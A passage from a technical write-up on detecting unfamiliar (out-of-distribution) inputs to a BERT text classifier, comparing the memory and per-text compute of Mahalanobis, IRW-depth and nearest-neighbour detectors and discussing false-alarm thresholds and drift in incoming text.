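| One shared matrix at each of 12 layers | 28 MB |
| A matrix for each of 150 classes at each of 12 layers | 4.2 GB |
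| 15,000 reference vectors at one layer | 46 MB |
| 15,000 reference vectors at each of 12 layers | 553 MB |
| One shared matrix at each of 32 layers | 2.1 GB |
| 15,000 reference vectors at each of 32 layers | 7.9 GB |

Darrin and colleagues say their method stores $L$ covariance matrices instead of one, but their formulas use a separate matrix for each class, so the actual number is $L\times C$. For the 77 classes of Banking77 and 12 layers, these matrices take up about 2.2 GB.

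Storing vectors takes less space than storing a covariance matrix only when there are fewer texts than dimensions. This is true of CLINC150's separate class matrices, since each class has 100 texts. The 15,000 vectors used to compute the 1,800 matrices take up about an eighth of the space, and the matrices can be recomputed from them.

### Time per text

With a shared covariance matrix, the detector can transform a new vector once and compare it with all the class means, which takes about 0.7 million multiplications per layer for 150 classes. Using a separate matrix for each class takes about 88 million, and an exact nearest-neighbour search over 15,000 texts takes about 11.5 million.

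The amount of computation IRW depth needs depends on how it is implemented. Colombo and colleagues describe it as proportional to the number of random directions, reference texts and dimensions. They contrast this with the cubic time needed to invert a covariance matrix, although that inversion happens only once, during fitting. Computed from scratch with 1,000 directions and 15,000 texts, one depth takes 11.5 billion multiplications, far more than a Mahalanobis distance. If the detector projects and sorts the reference texts in advance, a new text needs only about 0.8 million multiplications and a quick search in each sorted list. The lists take 60 MB per layer.

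BERT-base uses each of the roughly 85 million weights in its 12 layers once per token, so a 20-token query takes about 1.7 billion multiplications. Computing Mahalanobis distances at all 12 layers adds about 0.5% to this with a shared covariance matrix, and more than 60% with a separate matrix for each class.

Darrin and colleagues measured the time that each way of combining layers adds for one text:

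| Method | Added time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Mean or minimum | 0.03 |
| Cosine score | 0.14 |
| LOF | 0.50 |
| IRW depth | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 1.14 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.82 |

The Mahalanobis time is surprisingly long, because computing a distance between profiles of 12 scores takes only about 150 multiplications per class. The software probably accounts for more of this time than the method does. All the added times are under 6 milliseconds, so accuracy and memory matter more when choosing an aggregator.

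### Setting the threshold

With $n$ held-out familiar texts, a detector that flags everything above the $k$-th lowest score has an expected false-alarm rate of $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$. For $n=1{,}000$ and a target of 5%, $k$ is 951. The actual rate varies between held-out sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 texts and about 2 points for 100, so a detector calibrated on 100 texts could easily have a false-alarm rate of 2% or 8%. Using separate thresholds for short, medium and long texts increases this variation because each threshold is set from fewer texts.

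The 5% false-alarm target is a convention, and it can be a poor one when unfamiliar text is rare. Colombo and colleagues treat the share of unfamiliar text in real use as unknown. If 100 of 10,000 daily texts are unfamiliar and the detector catches 90 of them, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of the flagged texts are unfamiliar. The number of flagged texts that people can handle is often a better basis for the threshold. A target of 0.1%, however, requires at least 999 held-out texts.

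### When familiar text drifts

A threshold is valid only while familiar text resembles the held-out texts. Suppose the average familiar vector moves by 0.2 standard deviations along each of 768 uncorrelated directions. The shift would be hard to notice in any one direction, but across all of them it adds $768\times0.2^2\approx 31$ to the average squared distance. With an accurate covariance matrix and normally distributed vectors, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 20%. Harmless drift in style affects detectors that keep information about style, such as Avg-Avg, more than a last-layer CLS detector, even if the classifier still labels the texts correctly.

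A rising number of alarms can also mean that more unfamiliar text is arriving, and the median score helps to distinguish this from drift. In this example, drift raises the median by about 31. If 5% of the texts were unfamiliar and the rest unchanged, the median would rise by less than 3.

If only the threshold is out of date, a few hundred recent texts that a person has confirmed as familiar are enough to reset it. Larger drift requires new means and covariances. Adding unchecked recent traffic to the reference set is risky because the detector learns to accept any unfamiliar text that traffic contains. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a detector that scored 0.326, below chance, when the reference data included the class designated as unfamiliar, and 0.911 after that class was removed from training.

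Retraining the classifier changes its hidden states, so the stored statistics become obsolete. The designer must then run all the reference texts through the new model and repeat the fit at every layer, which is a reason to keep the texts as well as their vectors.
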